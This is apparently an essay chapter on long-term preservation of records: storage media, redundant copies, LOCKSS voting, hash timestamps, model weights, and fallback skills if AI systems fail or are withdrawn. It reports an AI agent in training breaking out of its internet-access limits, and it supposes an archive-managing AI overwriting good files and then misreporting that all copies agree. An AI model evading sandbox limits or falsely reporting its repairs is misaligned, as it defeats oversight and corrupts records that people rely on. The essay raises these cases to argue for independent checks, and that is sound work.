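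Archives use AI most widely for transcription. It can turn vast amounts of handwriting that nobody has time to read into searchable text. It can also transcribe recorded speech, including interviews with people whose languages or trades are dying out, and translate the results for readers elsewhere. But in 2024 Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that about 1% of the transcripts they made with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition program, contained phrases that nobody had spoken. Newer systems probably make fewer such mistakes, but they may still replace a rare surname or a local word for a tool with a more common one. If an archive keeps the original image or recording beside the transcript, later readers can correct these errors.

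## How can records be kept readable and genuine for centuries?

An archive may need to keep an old interview and its transcript for centuries. It needs a medium that lasts that long, or staff who copy the files before the old medium fails. It also needs spare copies in case of fire, instructions for reading the files, and evidence that nobody has changed them.

Some records have lasted for millennia by luck. In the 12th century BC, Chinese astronomers carved observations of eclipses on animal bones and tortoise shells. Baker, Shah and colleagues recount in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* that, about 3,200 years later, researchers used these records to estimate that the Earth, treated as a clock, had drifted by just over seven hours. They then used that figure to estimate the viscosity of the planet's mantle. No archivist could have predicted this use. We only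 know about the bones that survived, so they are poor evidence of how long a typical bone lasts.

### Lifetimes in the laboratory and in practice

Magnetic tapes and hard disks degrade after a few years or decades, according to Nature Asia's *Glass offers a clear method for long-term data storage* (2026), so an archive that uses them has to keep replacing them. Other media can last much longer.

Microfilm holds photographs of pages, reduced until they are too small to read without a lens. Libraries have used it since the 1930s. Modern film on a polyester base is rated to last about 500 years in cool, dry storage, but a lot of older acetate film has already shrunk and begun to smell of vinegar.

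The Arctic World Archive, which opened in 2017 in a disused coal mine on Svalbard, also uses film. Piql, the Norwegian company behind it, prints digital files onto the film as patterns of tiny dots and can add ordinary readable text. In 2020 GitHub, a site where programmers share code, deposited 21 terabytes there on 186 reels. Permafrost keeps the mine cold without electricity, though Arctic warming makes this less certain. In 2016 meltwater ran into the entrance tunnel of the nearby seed vault but did not harm the seeds.

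Project Silica, at Microsoft, writes data inside glass with very short laser pulses. The team's 2026 paper in Nature, *Laser writing in glass for dense, fast and efficient archival data storage*, reports fitting 4.8 terabytes into a plate 12 centimetres square and 2 millimetres thick. That much data is equivalent to about two million printed books, according to Nature Asia (2026). One laser beam writes 25.6 megabits a second, so filling the plate would take about 17 days. The team has also switched to borosilicate, the glass in kitchen cookware, and the reading machine now needs one camera instead of three, according to Microsoft Research's *Project Silica’s advances in glass storage technology*. A plate of this cheaper glass holds only 2 terabytes. According to slides from Project Silica (2026), the research ended in 2025 and the laser is the only remaining obstacle to commercial use.

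DNA can hold far more in less space, because chemists can make strands that encode a file in the order of their four kinds of bases. In 2017 Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski stored about 2 megabytes this way, and it cost roughly $7,000 to make the DNA and $2,000 to read it. The Memory of Mankind project instead prints text and pictures on ceramic tiles and stores them in an Austrian salt mine. The Rosetta Disk, made by the Long Now Foundation in California, is a palm-sized nickel disc etched with about 13,000 pages.

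| Medium | Experience so far | Estimated lifetime | Capacity | Cost | To read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microfilm | About 90 years | 500 years | A few thousand pages a reel | Low per page | Lamp and lens |
| Piql film in the Arctic | Since 2017 | 500 years or more | About 110 gigabytes a reel | Moderate, with little upkeep | Lens for text, camera and software for data |
| Silica glass | A few years | Over 10,000 years | 2 to 4.8 terabytes a plate | No market price; costly laser | Microscope, camera and software |
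| DNA | Natural fragments about 2 million years old, from frozen ground | About 2,000 years in a cool climate, sealed in silica | Around 200 million gigabytes a gram in principle | Very high to write | Sequencing machine, chemicals and software |
| Ceramic tiles | About 5,000 years for clay tablets | Makers claim thousands of years | Up to a few million characters a tile | High per page | Eye or magnifier |
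| Nickel disc | About 20 years | Makers claim thousands of years | About 13,000 pages | High per page | Microscope |

Most of the estimated lifetimes come from accelerated ageing. Researchers heat samples to several temperatures, measure how fast they degrade, and extend the trend to ordinary conditions using a standard formula:

lifetime = A × exp(E / kT)

T is the absolute temperature, k is a physical constant, A depends on the material, and E is the energy needed to start the damage. Because E is in the exponent, a small error in it greatly changes the predicted lifetime. Suppose a film lasts one year at 80°C. If E is 1 electronvolt, the film should last about 830 years at 20°C. If E is really 0.8 electronvolts, it will last only about 220 years.

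The method also covers only the kinds of damage that researchers test for. Baker and colleagues report that manufacturers sold CD-ROMs as reliable for decades, or even 75 to 100 years, but that studies found they often last only two to five years. The 10,000-year estimate for Silica has a much larger margin because it is for a plate kept at 290°C. But the estimate leaves out mechanical stress and chemical corrosion, as Nature Asia points out, and dropping the plate is probably a bigger danger than heat.

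The equipment for reading a medium may also disappear long before the medium does. Somebody who finds a reel of microfilm in 500 years will see that it has writing on it, but could mistake a glass plate that holds data for ordinary glass, or DNA for dust. Microfilm or ceramic is therefore a better choice than the denser media for a basic set of instructions, while the denser media suit the bulk of an archive.

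### Five copies for a thousand years

Even the best medium can burn or get lost, so an archive also needs copies. Suppose it has five, each with a 10% chance of being lost in any decade, and suppose these losses are independent. At the end of every decade, staff replace any missing copies from the survivors. The archive loses everything only if all five copies fail in the same decade:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000

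At a 0.001% chance per decade of losing every copy to separate failures, the total risk over a thousand years is about 0.1%. If a shared cause, such as a war or a bad software update, also has a 1% chance per decade of destroying all the copies at once, the chance that any survive the thousand years falls to about 37% (0.99^100).

| Arrangement | Chance of losing everything in 1,000 years |
|---|---|
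| Five copies that nobody repairs | 99.99% |
| Five copies, repaired every decade | 0.1% |
| Ten copies, repaired every decade | 0.000001% |
| Five copies, repaired, with the shared cause | 63% |
| Ten copies, repaired, with the shared cause | 63% |

Going from five copies to ten does not reduce the risk of losing every copy to a shared cause. To bring that risk down to 1% over a thousand years, the archive would have to make the shared cause a hundred times less likely, or about one in 10,000 per decade.

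Baker and colleagues calculated the risk of losing data stored on a pair of identical disks. If nobody looks for hidden damage, the data have a 79% chance of being lost within 50 years. Checking three times a year cuts this to 0.8%, but the risk rises to 7.8% if one fault makes the next ten times as likely. According to *Requirements for Digital Preservation Systems*, even small correlations between failures can make the usual estimates of reliability "wildly optimistic".

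People often don't foresee how one disaster can disable both a data centre and its backup. When the attack of 11 September 2001 destroyed a data centre in New York, its backup across a river took over as planned. But staff couldn't reach the backup through the chaos in the streets, and without them it eventually stopped running.

In *Selecting efficient and reliable preservation strategies*, Altman and Landau (2019) ran hundreds of thousands of simulations of storage failures. Three copies checked every year did better than five unchecked copies, and five checked every year survived disk errors for a century. Companies that store data also fail, and they cite evidence that half of all firms disappear within a decade. If a recession or war could shut down two or three storage companies at once, they recommend keeping seven or eight copies and checking them weekly. The checks can be quick,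 because retrieving a few files is enough to show that a company is still operating.

### When one AI system runs every copy

An AI system could be very good at looking after an archive. It could detect a failing disk within minutes and replace the copy the same day, so ordinary faults would almost never destroy all five copies. But if one system ran all of them, a bad update, a stolen password or a mistaken decision that some records were duplicates could affect every copy, however far apart they were kept.

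The same system would do the repairs, so it could replace good files with damaged ones and then report that all five copies agreed. Nobody knows how likely this is, and the 1% in the example is only an illustration. But because the other risks are so small, the archive's survival would depend almost entirely on this system never making such a mistake.

LOCKSS, software developed at Stanford for libraries, is a good model for avoiding this. Its name stands for "lots of copies keep stuff safe", but LOCKSS's *Preservation Principles* also insists that no participant should control all the copies. CLOCKSS, an archive of academic publications that uses the software, describes how its computers check one another:

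1. One computer chooses a collection of files, invites a random sample of the others to vote on it, and sends each of them a new random number.
2. Each voter adds a random number of its own and computes a cryptographic hash from the two numbers and each file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and nobody can feasibly find a second file that matches it.
3. The first computer does the same calculation on its own files and compares the results.
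4. If one of its files differs from what most voters have, it gets a new copy from a voter in the majority, then checks that copy too.

The random numbers force a computer to read the whole file every time, instead of resending an old fingerprint after the file has decayed. Around 2014, CLOCKSS had 12 computers that each checked a given collection about every 100 days, so on average one of them checked it about every eight days.

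LOCKSS computers can still fail together. They all run the same program, and if they all collected a faulty file from the publisher, the majority would be wrong. Altman and Landau suggest checking the copies with several separately written programs. They also calculate that an archive needs at least 3s + 1 computers to withstand an attacker who has taken over s of them, so it needs seven to withstand two compromised computers. If a disaster might destroy another three, it needs ten. If a single AI system managed all ten and went wrong, all ten would be compromised, and the extra computers would offer no protection.

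### Instructions for a future reader

An intact file can still be useless if nobody recorded what it contains. Baker and colleagues describe a large technology company that closed a research lab and sent copies of its projects to another lab on tape. The tapes had no description of their contents, so when researchers later wanted some of the data, nobody could tell which tape held what, and there was too much to sort through.

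The main standard for avoiding this is the Open Archival Information System, or OAIS, which a committee of the world's space agencies wrote. ISO's *Space Data System Practices* (2025) is its third edition. OAIS requires an archive to store each file together with what a reader needs to make sense of it. For a table of test results from the vaccine factory, that would include:

- how the ones and zeros in the file stand for letters and numbers
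- what each column measures, and in what units
- how the test works, and which results mean that live virus remains

Each of these explanations is also a record, and may need its own explanation. To stop this going on forever, an archive has to decide who its readers will be and what they will already know. A note written for virologists doesn't have to explain what a virus is. CCSDS (2020), the space agencies' committee, says in its draft third edition that readers should be able to understand the material without help from the experts who produced it.

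The new edition also makes this easier to test. An archive must set specific tasks that its readers should be able to do with a record, such as using a dataset to calculate the density of electrons in the upper atmosphere. The archive can then compare their answer with one scientists got earlier. This is close to the stricter standard of preservation, which requires that people can use a record as well as store it. The archive could repeat the test every ten years with new readers who have never met the original scientists.

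Readers' knowledge can also shrink. If a country has fewer virologists in fifty years, its archive will have to explain more of the subject, but fewer people will be able to write the explanations. CCSDS recommends choosing a broad readership from the start, because explanations become harder to obtain over time. An archive of machine research should therefore ask for explanations that a science graduate could follow, while specialists can still check them. These explanations will still leave out the staff's tacit knowledge.

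The draft OAIS standard for archives allows an archive's "readers" to be computer systems, a gap that matters more with superintelligence. An archive could name an AI system as its only reader, pass every test, and hold nothing that a person could use. A public archive should be required to include people working without that system among its named readers.

Storing the original software is a poor substitute for written explanations, because keeping programs working is harder than preserving documents. Altman and Landau assume, cautiously, that each major operating system update breaks half of all programs for reading a format. They suggest keeping five independent programs for each format, testing them at every update, and converting the files when fewer than five working programs are available.

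### Proving that nothing changed

The libraries in LOCKSS can show that their copies agree, but someone who doesn't trust any of them needs outside evidence. Hashes can provide that too. If the vaccine factory prints the hash of its procedure in a newspaper in 2026, anyone with the file and the newspaper in 2126 can compute the hash again. If it matches, the file existed in exactly that form when the newspaper came out. The hash doesn't reveal the file's contents, so this also works for confidential records.

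An archive can cover a million files with one published hash by using a hash tree. It joins the files' hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this with the results until one hash is left after 20 rounds. To prove that a particular file was included, the archive needs only the 20 neighbouring hashes along the file's path to the top, which take up 640 bytes.

Companies and volunteers already do this. Since 1995 the firm Surety has published a hash in the New York Times every week, and a forger would find it extremely hard to alter every library's copy. In 2017 the programmer Peter Todd used a hash tree to timestamp about 750 million files from the Internet Archive in a single transaction on Bitcoin's ledger, which thousands of computers around the world keep a copy of.

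A timestamp shows only that a file existed by a certain date. The files that Todd timestamped in 2017 can be shown to come from before ChatGPT, but a timestamp added in 2026 can't show this for any text, however old. Archives therefore have good reason to timestamp their holdings now, before machines get better at faking old records.

Timestamps can also mislead if people see only some of them. A machine could make a hundred different forecasts of the pension fund's balance, timestamp them all, and later reveal only the one that came true. To prevent this, the official would have to ask for a single forecast in advance and have it published where everyone can see it is the only one.

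Hashes don't identify who made a file. For that, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, has a standard for attaching a signed history to photographs and other files. A photograph's history includes a hash of the picture and details such as which camera took it and whether somebody edited it with AI. The camera or program signs the history with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

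These signatures are useful but easy to lose, because many websites strip the history from pictures that people upload. Most genuine photographs have never had one, so a missing signature doesn't prove that a picture is fake. A signature's reliability also depends on the device that made it. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service after a user got one of its cameras to sign a picture that the camera hadn't taken.

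None of these methods shows that a record is true. If the factory wrote down the wrong temperature in 2026, the hash will prove in 2126 only that the record hasn't changed. This is still useful because historians will know who wrote what, but people have to check the temperature some other way.

### Renewing the proof

Hashes and signatures also become less secure as mathematicians find weaknesses and computers get faster. The American government published a hash method called SHA-1 in 1995. Researchers announced a serious weakness in 2005, and in 2017 a team from Google and a Dutch institute produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash.

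An archive can renew its proof if it acts before the old method fails:

1. It takes the original file together with the old hash and timestamp.
2. It computes a new hash of the whole bundle with a stronger method.
3. It publishes the new hash with a new date.

The new timestamp shows that the file and its old proof already existed when forging them was still infeasible. If the archive waits until the old method has failed, a new timestamp can no longer distinguish a genuine proof from a forged one. The 2017 attack was a limited threat to old records because the team had to prepare both files together. Nobody has shown how to make a file with the same SHA-1 hash as one that somebody else made earlier.

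Signatures need more urgent attention than hashes, because a large enough quantum computer could break the most widely used signature methods but would affect most modern hashes much less. The American standards agency published replacement signature methods in 2024. If each method lasts about 25 years, an archive meant to last a thousand years will have to renew its proofs about 40 times, and it can't miss many of those renewals. This is another reason to keep copies with independent libraries, because agreement between the copies is evidence that a record is genuine even when the cryptography is out of date.

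### Can a trained model be an archive?

AI models can answer questions about much of what people have written, but they are poor archives because they store very little of it word for word. In 2025 John Morris and colleagues estimated that GPT-type models can memorise about 3.6 bits for each parameter (an adjustable number set during training). At that rate, a model with 70 billion parameters could hold about 32 gigabytes. Meta trained its Llama 3 model of that size on about 15 trillion fragments of words, or very roughly 60,000 gigabytes of text. Even if compression shrank the text to an eighth of its size, the model could hold less than 1% of it.

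Models also memorize famous books better than obscure ones, which makes them poor archives. In 2025, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues tested how much of various books they could extract from Llama 3.1. The model had a better than even chance of correctly reproducing short passages from 42% of the first Harry Potter book, compared with 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel. Any big library already has Harry Potter, and an archive is most useful for books that few others hold.

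A language model doesn't mark which of its sentences reproduce its training data and which are guesses, so a reader can't trace a claim to its source. Retraining makes this worse, because the next version may give a different answer, and nobody can compare the two unless someone has kept the old version. Companies can connect a model to a store of real documents, which works much better, but the documents are then the archive, which the model only helps readers search.

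A model's weights, or parameters, are still worth preserving. If a model recommends a pension reform in 2030, investigators in 2060 could run it again and ask what it would have recommended if the birth rate had been lower. To recreate the original case, they would also need the instructions and data the model was given and any tools it used.

The weights are easy to store. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes, which would fit on one plate of the cheaper glass. The instructions for running it can also be short. In 2023 the programmer Andrej Karpathy wrote a program of about 700 lines that runs Llama-type models. But understanding, in the OAIS sense, is much harder to provide, because nobody can explain what most of the numbers mean. Preserving the weights would therefore let people question the machine but not read its knowledge directly.

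### Who should hold the copies and the keys?

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That is better than deleting them, but the company may not last very long if Altman and Landau are right about the lifespan of firms. OAIS already requires archives to plan for their own closure. An AI company could plan for its own by giving a sealed copy of its weights to a national library, which has no product to sell and is likely to outlive the company.

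Copies of public records should be held by organisations that have as little in common as possible, in different countries and with different sources of money and different software. Baker and colleagues think that running out of money is the biggest threat, and that digital files survive a gap in funding less well than paper does. At least one copy should therefore be on film, glass or ceramic, which can last through a few decades without funding. LOCKSS objects that nobody can have much confidence in an archive that is only opened in an emergency. That is a fair objection, and the answer is to try reading a sample of the film every few years.

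AI systems can do most of the daily work, provided that each library chooses its own. If five libraries used the same company's system, a single fault could damage the records at all five. No system should be able to delete or overwrite records at more than one library, and large deletions should need the agreement of people at two or more libraries. A copy on film or glass also helps, because a machine that can only read it can't alter it.

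Most of these records should not be encrypted. If the keys are lost, every copy becomes unreadable at once, so making more copies doesn't reduce this risk. Medical records and dangerous material, such as weapon designs or the weights of some AI models, are exceptions. Altman and Landau recommend keeping at least four copies of each key, checking them every month, and storing them with people who don't hold the data.

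A key that is copied four times is four times as easy to steal. An archive can instead split the key between five organisations so that any three can rebuild it but two can't. This protects better against theft, but the key is more likely to be lost. If each organisation has a 10% chance per decade of losing its share, and lost shares are replaced only once a decade, the chance of losing the key within a thousand years is about 58%. If the organisations check and replace shares every year, the chance falls to about 1%. They would have to keep meeting every year for the whole thousand years, and no two of them should entrust their shares to the same AI system.

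## What happens if the machines fail or are withdrawn?

If the AI systems that look after an archive stop working, the files will still be there. People who relied on the same systems to make vaccines or run the power grid would have a more urgent problem. They would need fallback capability, which is the ability to do an essential task to an acceptable standard without the AI system that normally does it. How much they need, and how quickly, depends on what has gone wrong.

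| What goes wrong | How soon people must act | What they must be able to do | Would stored records help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical outage | Minutes to hours | Do the urgent work themselves and postpone the rest | A short checklist would; a library wouldn't |
| Withdrawal by a company or government | Days to months | Keep essential work going while they set up a substitute | Yes, if they hold their own data in a form other systems can read |
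| Loss of power or chips | Hours for power, years for chips | Restart the grid, or choose which tasks the remaining machines do | Yes, if people can read them without a computer |
| Capture by a small group | Days to months | Recognise slanted advice and run public services without the captured system | Partly, as evidence of what has changed |
| Undetected error | Unknown, because the damage starts before anybody notices | Compare the machine's claims with the original evidence | Yes, they may be the only way to find the error |
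| Systems that no longer serve human aims | Possibly decades, but it gets harder with time | Notice the drift, know of alternatives and have the power to choose one | Yes, but they would not be enough |

### Outages

AI services fail often, though seldom for long. On 11 November 2026, a fault disrupted logins and several ChatGPT features for about ten hours, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT Down?*. Two weeks later, some users had problems for 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026). Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT was down* describes a much shorter failure.

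IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT Down For Thousands As Outage Also Hits Claude And Grok* cites a tracking service that logged 192 ChatGPT incidents in the eleven months to early September and put the average time to fix an OpenAI outage at 456 minutes. Multiplying these figures gives about 61 days, which greatly exaggerates the disruption because some incidents affected only one feature and others probably overlapped. The trackers also count errors and complaints, which are a poor guide to how much work people lost.

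Most people can wait ten hours for a chatbot to come back, but a surgeon who loses her AI system halfway through an operation has to continue without it, with no time to learn from a book. She needs to already know how to finish the operation safely, and a checklist on the wall would help.

Competition among AI suppliers protects well against most outages. If three companies' systems are each unavailable 1% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three will be down together for only about 32 seconds a year. But failures aren't always independent. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, all had problems at about the same time, although IBTimes Australia notes that they run on largely separate equipment. This may have been a coincidence, but one failure could also cause the next if users who lose one chatbot rush to another and overload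 it.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns. Economists used the ban to study what happens when people suddenly lose an AI tool. They compared programmers in Italy with programmers in nearby countries, using public GitHub records of their work.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that the chance of an Italian programmer releasing a finished version of a program on a given day fell by about half for two business days and then recovered. Such releases are rare even in normal times, and broader measures of activity showed no clear fall.

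The same economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, later replaced that study with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), with very different results. It compared the activity of more than 36,000 users over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before overall, though slightly less on routine tasks such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two business days of the ban. One explanation is that they had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes.

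Eight days is a short time in a software project, but *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 programmers for 16 weeks and found that output was 6.4% lower during the ban. Programmers also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages, which the study counts as a loss of learning. This measure is doubtful, because someone who has ChatGPT write code in an unfamiliar language will seem to have learned it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who worked that way learned very little.

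There are good reasons why the loss was only 6.4%. ChatGPT had been public for just four months, so nearly all of these programmers had learned to work without it. They could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code, and many people seem to have got round the ban by disguising their location. We therefore can't learn much from the Italian studies about programmers who have never worked without AI and have nothing else to switch to.

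### Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's pause

In June 2026, users of a leading AI model lost access to it without notice. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, three days after their release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

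Few people can have come to depend on a model within three days, and the order did not cover Anthropic's older models. Anthropic says that several weaker models, including ones from OpenAI and a Chinese company, did just as well at the task that had alarmed the government, which was finding certain flaws in software. But the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to approved partners, according to the German broadcaster DW. Having competing suppliers offers less protection if the same government can restrict them all.

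Companies also withdraw products for their own reasons. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reports that within a week of bringing the model back, Anthropic planned to remove it from ordinary subscriptions until it had more computing capacity. Customers could still pay for each use, and the company gave subscribers a few more days after complaints. A hospital with a fixed budget might find a large price rise almost as disruptive as a ban.

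OpenAI's pause in September differed in that the company was restricting its own work. On 20 September an AI agent in training got round the limits on its internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped letting them use tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the restart to 1 October. The company restarted training and internal use, so the pause probably had little effect on customers.

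During the pause, OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI therefore relied on AI agents to help decide whether it was safe to switch other AI agents back on.

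All these interruptions were brief or partial. People could wait, use another system or go back to working as they had a few months earlier. Nobody has yet seen what happens when a whole society loses its most capable machines for a year.

The OpenAI case also suggests a reason to keep the ability to work without the machines, even if they never break down. A company that finds a dangerous fault in its model should switch the model off. But if thousands of hospitals couldn't treat patients without it, the company and the government would have a strong reason to leave it running.

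### Power, chips and the comparison with electricity

On 28 April 2025 most of mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity. Engineers had restored nearly all of it by the next morning. Restarting a grid is hard because most power stations need electricity to start. Grid operators keep some stations that can start on their own, such as hydroelectric plants, and rehearse the order in which to reconnect everything else. The engineers could also draw power from France and Morocco.

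If an AI system in a data centre ran the grid, the grid would need the data centre to restart after a total blackout, but the data centre could run only briefly without grid power. Engineers who had practised the restart procedure, and had a printed copy of it, could solve this problem within hours. If the only copy were in the data centre, they would have to work out the procedure again during the blackout.

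A shortage of chips would develop much more slowly. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a war there could cut off new supplies, but existing chips would keep working for several years. People would have to decide which tasks the remaining machines should do and train themselves to take over the rest. This might be one of the more manageable failures, provided somebody still knew enough to teach them.

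Many people think worries about dependence on AI are overblown because society already depends completely on electricity. Without electricity, a large city would run short of clean water within days, but hardly anyone thinks people should have refused to use it or that every citizen should practise living without it. This is a strong argument against trying to preserve every skill in everybody.

The comparison gives less reason to think that society could do without experts altogether. Engineers could restart the Spanish grid because thousands of them understand grids and practise for blackouts. Power failures are also obvious, and governments don't rely on electricity for advice, as they might on AI. Societies that depend on AI should probably keep a limited number of specialists in each essential field, with their own equipment and regular practice.

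Hospitals keep diesel generators and test them. They could similarly keep an older AI model on a local computer with its own power supply. This would deal with most outages, and a company couldn't withdraw a model that the hospital already had on its own computer. But if the hospital's main system had learned something false from its training data, a backup trained on the same data might well repeat it.

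### Errors and captured systems

An error in a trusted system can last for decades. From 1999 the British Post Office used an accounting program called Horizon, whose faults could make money appear to be missing from a branch. By 2015 courts had convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in branches, many for theft or false accounting. In 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in the program could have caused the shortfalls.

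Horizon was ordinary software, and many experts could have examined it. The branch managers often had good reason to think their accounts were right, but they couldn't see enough of the system's internal records to prove it. To find an error like this, people need the original evidence, access to the system's logs, and somebody who understands both. With a superintelligence, finding somebody who understands both would probably be the hardest part.

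More reliable machines can make the remaining errors harder to catch. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which ChatGPT answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly and users overlooked the mistakes 39% of the time. Current models make far fewer mistakes, but someone who has seen a long run of correct answers has little reason to check the next one carefully.

A system can also give bad advice because somebody wants it to. Tom Davidson and colleagues argued in 2025 that a few executives or officials might secretly make widely used AI systems loyal to themselves and use them to seize power. In the past, plotters have needed many people to cooperate. In March 1920 rebel soldiers occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Civil servants refused to carry out his orders, workers went on a general strike, and the coup collapsed within a week.

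Kapp's opponents succeeded because he had no one else to run the ministries and the railways. If machines had been doing that work, the officials would have had no work to withhold, however well they knew their old jobs. Their knowledge would be more useful after a coup, or early in one, when people could still switch to a system that the plotters didn't control. People would need officials who knew how to pay pensions and count votes. With separate copies of the laws and the electoral roll, they could also find what the plotters had altered.

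### Thirty years without trainees

How long a society could wait before training people again depends largely on when its last experts retire. Suppose a country's specialists in an essential trade are spread evenly between the ages of 30 and 60 when machines take over the work and training stops. If everybody retires at 60, the share of specialists left after t years is (30 − t)/30.

After 20 years a third of them remain, and the youngest is 50. After 30 years there are none. If a new specialist takes ten years to train, the outcome depends on when training restarts:

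| Year training restarts | Specialists left | Age of the youngest | Old specialists left when the first trainees qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 40 | 1,000 |
| 15 | 1,500 | 45 | 500 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 50 | None |
| 25 | 500 | 55 | None for the past five years |
| 30 | None | – | None for the past ten years |

Year 20 is therefore the last chance to start a new group that can finish the full training while an experienced specialist is still working. The country still has 1,000 specialists then, so it may not feel like an emergency. Their number falls to 500 by year 25 and 100 by year 29, so the trainees would have the fewest teachers just as they reached the most difficult work.

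If the machines failed in year 20, those same 1,000 people would also have to do the trade's work, so teaching would take time away from tasks such as making vaccines. If the machines failed in year 30, the country would have to start from its records. That might take much longer than ten years, since Fogbank's makers needed years to relearn a process even with some of the experts' help.

People can teach after they retire, so the deadline in the example is too early. If the specialists remained available until 70, it would move from year 20 to year 30. A country in serious trouble could also shorten the training and accept more mistakes. But the example also assumes that specialists who haven't done the work for 20 years can still do it well, which is too optimistic. If employers had already been hiring fewer juniors, so that the youngest specialist was 40 when training stopped, the last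 one would retire after 20 years instead of 30.

### Gradual disempowerment

A society might also let this deadline pass without any breakdown, because its leaders no longer needed the experts. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their economies, governments and culture in this way, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that large institutions currently serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because institutions need people. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, so companies make what workers want to buy. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials, and even a dictator has to keep his security forces on his side.

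If machines did this work better, companies and governments would have less reason to serve people. A government funded by taxes from AI companies could ignore its citizens without losing revenue. A company that insisted on human decisions would lose business to one that didn't. These changes would also reinforce one another, because companies that profited from replacing people could use the money to influence politics and public opinion. Competition among AI suppliers, which helps with outages, could therefore make this danger worse.

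Skills might disappear well before machines are good enough to replace them. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in a skill once they think AI will soon take it over. That would leave fewer people able to do the work and make automation more necessary. Suppose voters later elected a parliament that wanted to take the pension system back from a machine. If it had no people who could run the system, the vote would change very little.

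In 2022, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Mantas Mazeika called a similar process enfeeblement. In their account, organisations hand over more and more decisions to AI to keep up with their rivals. People who lose their jobs find it hard to re-enter the industry, and others see little reason to gain knowledge or skills. Eventually humanity depends completely on machines and can no longer govern itself.

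Enfeeblement is mainly a loss of ability, while Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned with disempowerment, a loss of bargaining power. Either could happen without the other. A well-educated population might have no influence if nobody needed its work or its consent, and people who understood very little might keep a lot of influence if they owned the AI companies and could sell their shares. Preserving skills would therefore help against enfeeblement but could not by itself prevent disempowerment.

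Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between a world where people are comfortable but have little say and one where they can't afford land, energy or food. They think that handing over control to AI could end in human extinction. That is their most speculative claim, because it requires people to lose every means of resisting, including the vote. They also say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping this loss of control. But if AI systems were honest and much wiser than people, they could warn people early and help them agree on a response. Kulveit and colleagues reply that well-behaved individual systems wouldn't be enough, because competition would still push everyone to hand over more control. Honest advice would surely improve people's chances, though it is hard to tell by how much.

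Pensioners seem to show that people can have influence without being economically useful. Most do no paid work, but governments in rich democracies take great care not to offend them because they vote. However, pensioners live among workers who are their children and who expect to draw pensions themselves one day. A society in which nearly everybody was economically unnecessary would be a much harder test of whether people can keep that influence.

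Countries that live on oil are a rough comparison because their governments can raise money without taxing many workers. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil-rich countries tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil did not make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and still is. If AI income works like oil income, a country's institutions before the money arrives may matter more than the money. But Norway still needed Norwegians to work as engineers in its oil industry and as officials in its government.

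## Is human knowledge worth keeping if machines know more?

Norway needed its engineers. A country with superintelligent machines wouldn't, and there is a simple argument that it would be wasting its time if it went on training them:

1. A superintelligence will be either reliable and willing to help people, or hostile to them.
2. If it is reliable and willing, it can store everything people know and teach it to anybody who asks.
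3. If it is hostile, it will be so much more capable than people that nothing they know could stop it.
4. Preserving human knowledge therefore makes little difference in either case.
5. Preservation takes up years of many people's lives, so they shouldn't bother with it.

Step 3 is hard to dispute, because a few thousand virologists and grid engineers would not defeat a superintelligence. Anyone worried about a hostile superintelligence should try to prevent one, and an archive won't help much with that.

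Step 1 is much weaker. MacAskill and Moorhouse criticise a similar "all or nothing" view that people will either fail to make AI safe and lose control for good, or succeed and then use it to solve all their other problems. They argue that some dangers, such as a takeover by whoever controls the machines, could arise even if the machines followed instructions. Others could arrive before a safe superintelligence exists to help with them.

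### Machines that are neither perfect nor hostile

Suppose a medical AI slightly underestimates how badly a common drug affects people with a rare kidney disease. The AI isn't hostile and would change its advice if shown the evidence. A kidney specialist might notice that too many of these patients are dying. She would miss many such errors, just as reviewers missed most of the weaknesses planted in a medical paper. But if specialists have a 10% chance of catching an error each year, it will probably be gone within seven years, whereas an error that nobody can catch could last indefinitely.

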